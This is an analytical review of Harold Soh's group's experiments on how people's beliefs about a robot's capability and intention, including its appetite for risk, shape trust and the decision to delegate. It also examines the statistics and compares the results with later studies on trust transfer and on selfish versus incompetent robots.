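# Robot capability and robot intention in human decisions to trust: the work of Harold Soh's group

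## The question and the drone experiment

Human trust in robots is a topic in human-robot interaction, a field that draws on robotics, psychology and older research on how operators work with automatic machinery. Misplaced trust can lead people to leave a machine jobs it does badly or take over jobs it would have done well. Most research has treated trust as a judgement of competence, which leaves out a robot's intentions. A passenger in a self-driving car may feel sure that it can handle a complicated street and still fear that it will compromise road safety to arrive sooner, or put its passenger's life above other people's in an emergency. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, use this example to separate beliefs about what a robot can do from beliefs about what it is trying to do, which the word "trust" often covers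 together. They then had 400 people choose whether to let a simulated drone act on its own, and found that both beliefs factored into the choice alongside overall trust.

Harold Soh, the last-named author of that paper, is an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore and director of the Collaborative Learning and Adaptive Robots group, according to his staff profile, *Harold SOH Soon Hong*. He did the drone work with Yaqi Xie, Indu Bodala and David Hsu of the same university and Desmond Ong of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues had already studied how trust in a robot's capability carries over from one task to another, but they assumed that robots do not deceive on purpose and did not consider intention.

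### What the authors mean by trust

Work on automation in the 1990s set the pattern for later research on trust. According to Xie and colleagues, Muir found that operators gave higher trust ratings to more reliable machinery and then relied on it more, and Lee and Moray found that operators were more likely to rely on a machine when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Both results can be explained without considering the machine's intentions.

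Researchers have never agreed on a definition of trust. Some treat it as an estimate of how likely the other party is to do a particular thing. Critics object that this leaves out what the trusting person stands to lose. Xie and colleagues adopt a working definition from robotics, in which trust is a hidden variable that summarises a person's past experience with a robot. Since nobody remembers every past encounter, the person uses this summary to predict what the robot will do next and to decide whether to depend on it. The variable is hidden in the sense that no instrument measures it directly. As Soh put it in NUS Computing's *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020), "you don't actually see trust", but it affects behaviour, and an observer can infer it from that behaviour.

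People also differ in how readily they trust before they have met any robot. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust, which lasts from one situation to the next. Learned trust comes from dealing with a particular machine and can change quickly as evidence arrives. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in robots, divides learned trust into an initial and a dynamic layer. The drone experiment mostly concerns learned trust, but some participants were presumably more trusting than others from the start, and the researchers chose their statistics with this in mind.

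For the other side of the relation, the qualities that make someone seem worth trusting, much later work goes back to a model of trust between people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed the existing lists of such qualities and reduced them to three:

- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. An employee may be excellent at technical analysis and hopeless with an important customer, and colleagues will trust that employee with the first job only.
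- **Benevolence** is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. The authors' example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone devoted to profit at any cost is perfectly consistent and still fails the test, unless the trusting person shares the principle.

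*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes this division as one of two very influential psychological models of trust. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* cites a meta-analysis of 132 studies that supported this model across many kinds of organisation.

Capability in the drone study corresponds closely to ability, but intention is harder to place. Mayer and colleagues remark that "intentions" can cover more than goodwill towards the person trusting, but in the drone game the word has a much narrower meaning. It mainly refers to appetite for risk, which is whether the drone goes for a few safe targets or many dangerous ones. A drone's gambling doesn't imply ill will towards the player, who may simply not want to gamble. Integrity is probably the closest of the three older categories, because it also depends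 on whether one party accepts the other's principles, though the fit is loose. The car passenger's fear about whose life counts involves much higher stakes than anything the drones did.

Throughout the experiment, players can only guess at a drone's true success rate and its true rule for choosing. Xie and colleagues call these guesses inferred capability and inferred intention, and they set out to relate the guesses, rather than the true values, to trust.

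### The game

The researchers recruited 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The average age was just under 39, and 48% were women. Only workers with an acceptance rate of at least 99% could join, and only once. The survey took 30 minutes and paid $3, with a chance of a further $10 for people who scored well in the game. Everyone had to answer attention questions correctly and could practise on a trial scenario before starting.

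The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups of 200. They told the robot group that a robot would choose where the drone flew, and the human group that another player would steer it remotely. The same software made the choices in both cases. Each participant encountered only one of four drone types, so an even split would put 50 people in each of the eight combinations of group and drone type.

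Each of the three tasks involved a choice between two locations, A and B. In the searching task, the drone photographed targets, and the locations differed in weather and number of targets. In the mapping task, it photographed terrain. The weather was the same at both locations, but A yielded a wide map of low accuracy and B a narrow map of high accuracy. In the fire-fighting task, the drone dropped water or chemicals, and the locations differed in the intensity of the fires and the number of targets.

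These overlaps let the researchers test capability and intention separately. Searching and mapping both require the drone to take photographs in a given kind of weather, but mapping involves a different choice, between coverage and accuracy. Searching and fire-fighting involve the same choice, between a safe small gain and a risky large one, but require different skills. A player who has watched several searches therefore has some evidence of how well the drone will photograph terrain, but none of how much it values accuracy. The same player has some evidence of how willing the drone is to take risks with fires, but none of how well it can fight them.

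Every player began with five search scenarios. In each one, the player first said which location they would choose, which one they expected the drone to choose, and whether they thought it would succeed there. They then decided whether to let the drone choose or to take control and send it to A or B themselves, and wrote down why. The game then showed the outcome and the points. After the five scenarios, the player rated three statements from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement): that the drone is excellent at finding targets in all weather conditions (inferred capability), that it tries to find more targets by taking the riskier option (inferred intention), and that, overall, the player trusts it to do the task autonomously (overall trust). These ratings are the study's main measures. A high intention rating means only that the player sees the drone as a risk-taker, not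 that they approve or disapprove.

Players were given information to help them predict the drone's choice. The example screen that Xie and colleagues reproduce, from the human group's version, showed an 80% chance that the other player would pick A and a 20% chance of B, based on past behaviour. It also listed success rates of 50, 30 and 10% for the three kinds of weather.

Players always lost points for taking control of the drone, three in the paper's example. A successful mission earned all the points on offer and a failed one earned none, so a player who took control and failed ended with a loss. The text of the choice offers control only over the drone's destination, and the authors mention no change in its odds of success under remote control. If the odds stay the same, a player who expects the drone to fly to the player's own favourite location has no reason to take control, however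 poor the drone's abilities are. Taking control corrects a bad choice of location more than a lack of skill, so the game was likely to give intention a large part in the decision.

Delegation is also an imperfect sign of trust, because players lose three points if they don't let the drone decide. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and they warn that people can act as if they trusted someone for other reasons. A player who lets the drone decide may trust it or may just want to keep the points.

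After the five searching scenarios, each participant did three mapping scenarios and three fire-fighting scenarios, with the order of the two tasks balanced across participants. The steps were the same, except that the game no longer showed outcomes, because new results might have changed what people believed about the drone. The researchers wanted to see how people would act on the beliefs they brought from the searching task. Each person therefore did eleven scenarios in total, but the paper's main analysis lists ten, without an explanation for the difference.

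A closing questionnaire asked again about trust, capability and willingness to take risks. The survey also included eight questions from Schaefer's published trust scale, and at the end participants picked which of four descriptions, such as highly capable but conservative, best fitted the drone. The authors compared the location each player preferred with the location the player expected the drone to choose, to measure whether the player saw the drone's aims as matching their own. They call this intention alignment.

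### Four drones

Each of the four types had high or low capability and was either risk-seeking or risk-averse. Capability was a set of success rates in the searching task.

| Weather | High-capability drone | Low-capability drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

If the example screen is typical, a strong drone succeeded more often than advertised in all weather, while a weak one did so under a clear sky but failed every time in any other weather. That gap is large enough that five trials could plausibly reveal it.

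Intention was a formula. The software gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much that outcome is worth, and weighted it by its probability. It then chose the location with the higher total. The utility function was

U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

where o is the outcome and α sets the attitude to risk. With a positive α each extra unit adds less than the one before, which makes the drone cautious. With a negative α each extra unit adds more, and long shots become attractive. Xie and colleagues used α = 0.8 for the risk-averse drones and α = −0.2 for the risk-seeking ones.

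The formula divides by zero at α = 0, so that case needs a separate definition. The paper gives U = α, which would make every outcome worth nothing. The correct definition is U(o) = o, because when α is close to zero, e^(−αo) is approximately 1 − αo, and the fraction approaches o. *Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms Under Various Preferences* (2017), a paper on assigning objects to people, uses the same function and defines this case correctly. The error doesn't affect the drone experiment, since no drone had α = 0.

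An invented choice shows the formula at work. Suppose a high-capability drone can find 3 targets in clear weather or 8 in a thunderstorm, and let o be the number of targets found. A failed mission has a utility of zero, so only success counts. For the risk-averse drone the two options come to

- clear: 1.00 × (1 − e^(−2.4)) / 0.8 = 1.14
- storm: 0.66 × (1 − e^(−6.4)) / 0.8 = 0.82

and it takes the 3 safe targets. For the risk-seeking drone they come to

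- clear: 1.00 × (1 − e^(0.6)) / (−0.2) = 4.11
- storm: 0.66 × (1 − e^(1.6)) / (−0.2) = 13.05

and it flies into the storm. (Only comparisons within one drone mean anything; the 4.11 and the 1.14 are on different scales.)

The cautious setting is more extreme than the risk-seeking one. At α = 0.8 utility can never rise above 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a storm can never be worth more than about 0.83 to the cautious drone. Two certain targets are worth 1.00, so the cautious drone would choose them over a thousand in a storm. The risk-seeking drone behaves much more like a neutral drone, which just counts expected targets. In the example above, a neutral drone would compare 3 with 5.28 and choose the storm too. The two differ when the options are closer. Offered 6 targets in clear weather or 9 in a storm, the neutral drone narrowly chooses clear weather (6 against 5.94), while the risk-seeking one chooses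 the storm (11.60 against 16.66).

The paper does not report which success rates the software used when it chose a location, which matters for the low-capability drones. If it used the true rates in the table, a weak drone would give rain and storms a value of zero whatever its α, so both weak types would head for clear weather whenever a location had it. Players could then hardly tell the risk-seeking drone from the risk-averse one by watching where they went. If the software used rates like those on the players' screen, the weak risk-seeking drone could sometimes fly into bad weather and fail, and players could more easily recognise its attitude to risk.

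### Five predictions

Soh's team proposed that people form beliefs about a robot's capability and intention by watching it, then use those beliefs to decide whether to rely on it in new but related tasks. They divided this idea into five hypotheses, testing the first four on the robot group alone and the fifth by comparing the two groups.

1. People who watch a robot perform will form beliefs about both its capability and its intention.
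2. The two beliefs will carry over to new tasks separately. What players think of the drone's photography should follow it to mapping, and what they think of its boldness should follow it to fire-fighting.
3. Both beliefs will contribute to the overall trust that people report.
4. Both beliefs will also influence the decision to delegate.
5. People will trust the drone more when they think another person is choosing for it. Earlier experiments had found people more trusting of other humans than of decision aids, and more trusting of them than of software opponents in economic games, even when the opponent's behaviour was identical.

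## What participants inferred about the drone and carried to new tasks

### Telling the drones apart

By the end of the searching task, players who had watched a high-capability drone rated its capability at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.29 among those who had watched a low-capability one. Risk-seeking drones averaged 0.66 on the intention scale and risk-averse drones 0.42. (Xie and colleagues report the 0-to-100 ratings as fractions of 1.) Both differences are much too large to be due to chance, which supports the first hypothesis.

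The ratings were still surprisingly close to the middle of the scale. A strong drone succeeded two times out of three even in a thunderstorm, yet players gave it only 52 points. The wording probably explains some of this, since few people would call a drone "excellent" in all weather after five flights. It is harder to explain why players gave the cautious drones 42 points for risk-seeking, because the formula made those drones avoid risk almost regardless of what they gave up.

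It is unclear how many people these figures cover. Xie and colleagues report that they cover only the 200 people in the robot group, but their t-tests for the two gaps have 398 degrees of freedom. A t-test comparing two separate groups has two fewer degrees of freedom than it has people, so 398 implies all 400 participants. The other published numbers are more consistent with 200. With a gap of 0.24 and a t value of 5.99, the standard deviation of the intention ratings would be about 0.40 for 400 people, or 0.28 for 200. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.40 means that most people answered near one end or the other, which seems unlikely for this question. The 398 may be an error, but both gaps would be highly significant in either case.

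Players did not completely separate a drone's skill from its boldness. Inferred capability differed by about 0.08 between drones with the same true capability, compared with about 0.2 between drones whose true capability differed. The figures for intention were similar. Chance would produce some of the 0.08 difference, but probably not all.

At the end of the survey, participants chose one of four descriptions of their drone, and their choices show more clearly where they went wrong. Each cell below gives the percentage of the robot group, then of the human group.

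| Actual drone | Called capable, risk-taking | Called capable, cautious | Called weak, risk-taking | Called weak, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, risk-taking | 65 / 75 | 20 / 15 | 15 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Capable, cautious | 25 / 17.5 | 57.5 / 72.5 | 7.5 / 5 | 10 / 5 |
| Weak, risk-taking | 12.5 / 27.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 70 / 65 | 10 / 5 |
| Weak, cautious | 10 / 10 | 22.5 / 52.5 | 15 / 12.5 | 52.5 / 25 |

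Both groups averaged about 60% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. The weak, cautious drone was the hardest to identify. In the robot group, 22.5% of participants mistook it for a capable, cautious drone. In the human group, 52.5% made that mistake, twice as many as identified it correctly.

Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons. Each player met only one drone and had nothing to compare it with, and a cautious drone picks easy sites, so its success rate overstates its ability. A weak drone succeeds 66% of the time in clear weather. If it flew to a clear site in all five scenarios, about 45% of players would see it succeed four or five times. These players would have little reason to call the drone weak unless they noticed that it never tried anything difficult. A bold drone of the same ability fails in every storm, so players soon see that it is weak. Players therefore have to take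 into account what a drone was trying to do when they judge its ability.

It is still unclear which success rates the software used to choose sites, but the table suggests that they were probably not the true ones. With the true rates, the two weak drones would mostly have flown to the same places. But 82.5% of the robot group recognised the weak, risk-taking drone as a risk-taker, and only 25% said the same of the weak, cautious one, so the two must have behaved differently.

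The table's percentages also don't fit a sample of 50 people per drone type. Every entry is a multiple of 1/40, and 50 people could not produce figures such as 57.5% or 22.5%. The percentages seem to come from 40 people per type, which would leave out a fifth of the sample, and Xie and colleagues give no reason for leaving anyone out.

It is also uncertain how much of this players inferred from watching. The example screen showed players a forecast of where their partner would go. If every player had such a forecast, some of their beliefs about intention came from the screen. Their beliefs about capability are better evidence for the hypothesis, at least if all players saw the same advertised success rates, because then they could have learned whether their drone was strong or weak only from the outcomes.

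### From searching to mapping and fire-fighting

To measure transfer, Xie and colleagues took the absolute difference between each person's rating in the searching task and their rating in a later task. A small difference means the belief carried over nearly unchanged.

| Average change from searching | To mapping | To fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Inferred intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

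The second hypothesis predicted this pattern. Capability ratings changed less in mapping, which needs the same skill as searching (p = 0.02), and intention ratings changed less in fire-fighting, which involves the same kind of choice as searching (p = 0.0003). Xie and colleagues mistakenly describe the intention result as greater transfer from searching to mapping. By their own definition, a smaller change means more transfer, and intention ratings changed by 0.16 in fire-fighting and 0.22 in mapping, so the numbers support the hypothesis.

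Ratings of overall trust, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the two later tasks, mapping and fire-fighting. This makes sense if overall trust combines several beliefs, because each task resembled searching in one respect and differed from it in another. A researcher who had asked only about overall trust would have concluded that the two tasks were about equally similar to searching.

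The evidence for separate transfer is thinner than the p-values suggest. The difference in capability is three points on a 100-point scale. Some change is also inevitable, since nobody puts a slider in exactly the same place twice. If a person's answers wandered with a standard deviation of 10 points, two answers would differ by about 11 points on average even though the person's opinion had not changed at all. Two players picked at random would differ by roughly 27 points, assuming that ratings varied as much as the t-test implies for 200 people. The 14 and 17 points for capability are both nearer to 11 than to 27. Players seem to have carried their opinion of the drone's skill to fire-fighting almost as readily as to mapping, although it had never fought a fire in front of them. (People who rate everything high or everything low would also look consistent, so even this is not pure transfer.)

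The intention result is larger, but it may depend on how the statements were worded. Xie and colleagues adapted them to each task and printed only the searching versions. Mapping had no riskier option, only a choice between coverage and accuracy. If the mapping statement concerned accuracy, the 0.22 comes from comparing answers to two different questions, and it would be large whether or not players still saw the drone as a risk-taker. If it concerned risk, players had to rate something that the task did not involve. The fire-fighting statement could keep nearly the same wording as the searching one. Similar wording might also have kept the capability ratings for searching and mapping close together. The full questionnaire would show whether the pattern could partly reflect how similar the questions were.

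The experiment also can't show whether the beliefs players carried over were correct, because the researchers never gave the drones success rates or a rule for making choices in mapping and fire-fighting. They left these out because nobody was going to see the results. Correct beliefs matter a great deal to people who use a real machine. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), a study of how people use one chatbot answer to predict others, gives an example in which one model beats another on every question but still produces more errors in use, because its strengths don't match what people expect from the answers they have seen.

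### Other evidence on transfer

The idea that trust spreads to similar tasks came from an earlier experiment by Soh and colleagues with 32 people recruited on a university campus. Participants watched a real robot with an arm do household jobs in a mock studio apartment, and separately rode in a self-driving car simulated in virtual reality. The robot's two categories of task were picking up objects and moving around the room, and the car's were parking and handling junctions, roundabouts and lane merges.

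Participants first sorted twelve tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of them. After watching the robot either succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, they rated the same three again. The researchers kept the failures mild, such as a missed grasp or a car that stopped short of its parking space, so that participants would not lose all trust at once.

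In the household setting, participants' trust in the robot on an unseen task differed from their trust on the observed task by only 0.28 points when both tasks were in the same category, but by 1.78 points when they were not. The driving results showed the same pattern. The demonstrations still changed ratings for the other category, so participants who saw a robot drop a cup also trusted it slightly less to navigate. After successes, trust transferred more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. In the driving task, the difference in trust was 1.25 for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. The printed household figures, 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, contradict the sentence they appear in and were probably swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

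The gap of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale is much more impressive than three points in a hundred. But the procedure may have contributed to it, because sorting tasks into groups just beforehand gives people a strong hint about which ones should get similar ratings. The exact sizes of the differences are also uncertain, since there were only 32 participants, each of whom saw two demonstrations.

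Soh's team also gave participants a general questionnaire about trust in the robot, based on Muir's work. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in unseen tasks of the same category and difficulty as the observed ones, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different category. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust can account for almost nine tenths of the variation in the first case, but only about a quarter to a third in the second. Participants therefore seem to have answered the general questions largely with the observed tasks in mind.

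This experiment covered only capability, as did a much larger one by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, in which 240 people did three tasks with a single simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. For each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

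People carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. The lower figure comes from the preregistered model, which allows for some people being more optimistic than others throughout. When the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the model, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Habitual optimism cannot explain that result, because the researchers had fixed the accuracies and randomised the order.

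Biswas and colleagues treat any spillover between these tasks as irrational. That standard is severe, because someone who thinks a well-made assistant tends to be good at many things could reasonably expect more of it in trip planning after seeing it do well with pictures.

They also found that people learned slowly within each task. For comparison they calculated how far a person following Bayes' rule would shift after each answer:

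step = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the estimate of its accuracy before that answer, t is the number of answers seen so far including the latest, and n₀ is the weight of the starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. The researchers worked out n₀ for each person by asking beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 50% with n₀ = 4 and sees a correct answer should move by 0.5/5, or 10 points. Participants moved in the right direction but covered only about half the distance, with estimates between 0.47 and 0.52 of the Bayesian step. If the drone players were equally slow, that would help to explain why five flights left their ratings so near the middle.

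As in the drone study, people partly transferred their belief about a machine to a task they had not yet seen it do. The results fit less well with the idea that people choose what to transfer based on how similar the tasks are. Grammar, travel and picture questions have little in common, but people still transferred beliefs between them. Soh's earlier participants also transferred some belief between categories, so the results differ in degree. The 2026 study can't settle this disagreement because it had no pair of similar tasks for comparison.

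The shifts in belief between tasks do not establish that people judged the AI separately on each task. Compared with people starting the grammar task, those starting the travel task shifted their belief upwards by 7.4 points from where the previous task had left it, and those starting the picture questions by 9.0. But people who reached the picture questions had just seen the AI do worse at grammar or travel, while people who reached grammar had just seen it do better at something else. A general drift back towards a middling belief would produce the same shifts.

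Participants estimated how often the AI would be right, but nobody asked them what they thought it was trying to do, so the experiment provides no evidence about intention. The drone study's most distinctive claim about transfer, that people carry beliefs about a robot's aims to new tasks separately from beliefs about its skill, still rests on the 0.22 and 0.16 from the drone game.

### When the partner was supposedly human

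People may also draw different conclusions from the same behaviour depending on who they think produced it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study, cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which people were good at predicting another person's performance from one task to the next but poor at predicting a language model's.

In the drone experiment, the human group reported more overall trust than the robot group (p = 0.01). They also more often expected their partner to choose the site they would have chosen themselves (p = 0.04), agreed more strongly that the partner's decisions resembled their own (p = 0.0002), and rated the partner as more risk-seeking. Players apparently assumed that another person would think as they did, and kept some of that assumption after watching the partner play. Ratings of capability did not differ significantly between the groups.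 Xie and colleagues suggest that players saw capability as a property of the drone, since the other player only chose where it went.

The difference in trust is harder to interpret than the differences in alignment and similarity. The published trust statement is about trusting the drone to do the task autonomously, but the human group believed that another player was steering it. Xie and colleagues print two versions of the similarity statement, one for each kind of partner, but only one version of the trust statement. If both groups saw that version, it is unclear whether the human group was rating the drone, the other player or the pair.

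Higher reported trust did not lead to significantly more delegation (p = 0.32), so the fifth hypothesis held for reported trust but not clearly for delegation. The human group delegated slightly more, by about one standard error, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one. Xie and colleagues see marginal evidence of more delegation to the capable, risk-taking drone, but a result of p = 0.12 for one of four drone types is too weak to support a conclusion.

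Later research mostly agrees about behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found similar levels of trusting behaviour towards human and artificial partners. It also found no significant difference in reported trust, though its evidence was too weak to rule out a modest one. By contrast, in the lending-game experiment in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to hand their decisions to an algorithm than to a person.

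People can also trust a machine without handing over control when there is no human partner to compare it with. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 decisions about whether to reject an AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. Trust and delegation rose together, with a correlation of 0.52, but people kept control in 79.3% of the cases where they reported high trust. Most decisions were to use the help and check it, an option the drone players did not have.

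## How capability, intention and trust entered the decision to delegate

### Reported trust

The third hypothesis was that inferred capability and inferred intention both contribute to overall trust. Xie and colleagues tested it with a linear regression, a method that finds the weighted sum of some measurements that best predicts another. Using the robot group's ratings from all three tasks, as fractions of 1, they obtained

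reported trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × capability + 0.18 × intention

If two players see the drone as equally risk-seeking, but one rates its capability 10 points higher on the 100-point scale, the formula predicts about 4 points more trust from that player. A 10-point higher rating for risk-seeking predicts about 2 points more trust. Both weights are many times larger than their margins of error, so the data support the hypothesis.

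Each person supplied ten of the 2,000 data points, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers therefore used a mixed model with a separate baseline level of trust for each person, scenario and task. This limits how much people who trust everything can distort the result.

The weight on intention is a little odd because it is positive for everyone. On average, players who thought the drone was bolder also trusted it more, and the formula doesn't include whether the players themselves liked risk. Part of this link may come from the questionnaire, because all three statements used the same disagree-to-agree scale and a player who tends to agree with statements will score high on all of them. The personal starting levels remove some of that effect, but probably not all of it.

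### The choice itself

Delegation is a yes-or-no outcome, so the researchers used logistic regression for the fourth hypothesis. It predicts the log-odds of delegating, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of delegating to the chance of taking control. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of delegating, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%.

They added two measurements to capability and intention. Preference is 1 for a player who would have chosen the riskier location (in mapping, the more accurate map) and 0 for a player who would not. The trust residual is the part of reported trust that the first formula fails to predict. A player who rates both capability and intention at 0.5 should report trust of 0.51, so one who reports 0.70 has a residual of 0.19. The result was

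log-odds of delegating = 1.36 + 0.94 × capability − 1.80 × intention + 2.46 × trust residual − 2.35 × preference + 3.99 × preference × intention

The last term is zero for cautious players, so intention has a weight of −1.80 for them. For risk-seeking players, the term adds 3.99, which makes the weight +2.19.

If a cautious player rates the drone's capability at 0.5 and its risk-seeking at 0.2, and has a trust residual of 0, the log-odds of delegating are 1.36 + 0.47 − 0.36 = 1.47, which is an 81% chance. The other cases, with the same capability rating and trust residual, are as follows.

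| Perceived risk-seeking | Cautious player delegates | Risk-seeking player delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 77% |

The same perceived aim in a robot attracts some players and deters others. Xie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that intention alignment matters, meaning that people want a robot whose aims match their own.

Capability has a smaller effect. If a cautious player rates the drone's risk-seeking at 0.5, raising the capability rating from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the chance of delegating from 66% to 77%. This fits the rules of the game, because taking control apparently changed only the drone's destination. The same rules probably explain some of the alignment effect. Capability would probably matter more in a task where the person could do the job better than the robot.

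The trust residual also affects the decision. For the same cautious player, with capability at 0.5, the chance of delegating is 61% with a residual of −0.2 and 81% with a residual of +0.2. Xie and colleagues suggest that the residual reflects other influences on trust, such as the robot's appearance, the environment or the person. Appearance is an unlikely explanation, because everyone in the group played the same game. Personal history is more plausible. NUS Computing mentions an earlier study by Soh's team, with just over 30 people, in which those familiar with robots or video games trusted a robot more at first, while gender and computer use made no difference. But standard software subtracts stable differences between people when calculating a mixed model's residuals. If the researchers used that default, the residual mostly reflects changes from one scenario to the next, such as a reaction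 to the latest success or failure.

### Whether overall trust is enough

The paper's main conclusion is that overall trust alone does not adequately predict delegation. To test this, Xie and colleagues removed parts of the model and compared the results on two standard scores:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of terms the model estimates, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the decisions people made. Lower scores are better. Both formulas penalise extra terms because adding terms never makes the fit worse. With 2,000 observations, the penalty for each term is 2 points in AIC and 7.6 in BIC.

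| Model | AIC worse by | BIC worse by | Terms missing, judging by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust only | 81.98 | 59.58 | 4 |
| Without intention | 83.58 | 66.77 | 3 |
| Without capability | 39.29 | 28.09 | 2 |
| Without trust residual | 37.41 | 31.80 | 1 |

Analysts usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence, so the evidence clearly favors the full model. But the comparisons are less clean than their labels suggest. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the penalties. Each missing term makes the BIC gap 5.6 points smaller than the AIC gap, and the two gaps differ by almost exactly four, three, two and one times that amount.

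The full model has five terms besides its constant. The trust-only model has four fewer, which leaves room only for reported trust. It therefore apparently omits the player's own preference as well, although Xie and colleagues describe it as otherwise the same as the full model. That preference is separate from the player's beliefs about the drone, so some of the 82 points may come only from knowing what the player wanted.

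The conclusion probably holds despite this problem. The term that combines preference with intention has a z value of 8.55, meaning that its estimate lies 8.55 standard errors from zero. Squaring z roughly estimates how much −2 ln L would rise without that term, about 73. A trust-only model that kept the player's preference would still have three fewer terms than the full model. This would reduce its AIC penalty by 6 points, but its AIC would still be worse than the full model's by roughly 67 points or more.

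The evidence for capability is weaker. Its z value is 2.93, so removing it alone should raise AIC by about 7 points, but the increase in the table is 39. That model seems to omit a second term too, most likely the trust residual, since removing that alone raises AIC by 37 points.

Some algebra points the same way. The trust residual is reported trust minus the first formula's prediction, and substituting that into the second formula gives

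log-odds of delegating = 0.84 − 0.09 × capability − 2.24 × intention + 2.46 × reported trust − 2.35 × preference + 3.99 × preference × intention

Among players who report the same overall trust, the capability rating now makes almost no difference. (The substitution is only approximate if the researchers' residuals also left out personal starting levels.) Capability influences delegation, as the fourth hypothesis predicted, but it seems to do so through overall trust. Intention still has a large effect of its own, in opposite directions for cautious and risk-seeking players. So a robot with data only on a person's overall trust would mainly lack information about whether that person shared its aims.

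### Timing, aims and order

The regressions relate each decision to ratings the player gave afterwards. A player who has just paid to take control may report low trust partly to justify the expense. In the searching task, players had also seen the outcome before giving their ratings, so a success could raise the ratings attached to the earlier decision. Predicting each decision from the previous scenario's ratings would avoid both problems, but Xie and colleagues do not report this analysis.

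The researchers also assigned the drones' actual attitudes to risk at random, which would allow a stronger test. If alignment drives delegation, cautious players should delegate more often to drones that were actually cautious. The regressions instead use perceived boldness, which can differ between players for many reasons that the researchers did not control. The missing eleventh scenario is a smaller concern, though it leaves up to 200 decisions unaccounted for.

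The regression also pools two kinds of aim, so the 3.99 combines a preference for risk in two tasks with one for accurate maps in the third. Neither aim involved deceiving or working against a player.

Soh later described the decision as a sequence, telling NUS Computing in 2020 that people check whether a robot is capable "and then check whether it has similar intentions". The experiment shows that both beliefs matter, but it doesn't show which one people consider first. If people did screen for capability first, intention should matter little for drones they thought incapable, but the regression has no term that would detect this.

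### Later evidence on competence and motives

Later researchers have studied selfishness, a worse motive than a taste for risk. In 2024 Rezaei Khavas and colleagues published an online experiment with 100 people that compared how a robot's incompetence and its selfishness affect trust. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) describes the game. A player and a robot called Pepper search separate parts of a maze for gold coins, in seven rounds of 30 seconds. After each round both decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put their coins towards a team score or keep them. The team score is based on the product of the two contributions, so the team earns nothing in a round if either partner contributes nothing. Pepper proposes teamwork and cooperates for three rounds. After that it either finds no coins or keeps the ones it finds, and the team's loss is the same in both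 cases. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues found that people lost more trust in the selfish robot than in the incompetent one.

Nagy repeated part of this experiment with 23 valid participants facing the incompetent robot and 28 facing the selfish one. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.59). The separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain this result.

| Average rating | Robot found no coins | Robot kept its coins |
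|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |

Players thought the selfish robot was more competent and less moral, and the two differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score. But players didn't fully separate competence from morality. After the final round, they rated the two versions' performance almost the same, 3.91 and 3.88, although one had found four coins in that round and the other none.

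Players also made different choices with the two robots. In the final round, 5 of the 23 people with the incompetent robot kept their own coins, compared with 17 of the 28 with the selfish one. Nagy reports no significant difference in these decisions, but the test compared only the seven round-by-round percentages in each condition, including the rounds before the robot did anything wrong. Comparing individual players in the final round gives a p-value of about 0.01. By then, contributing to the team score was useless with either robot, so players were apparently more patient with the incompetent robot than with the selfish one.

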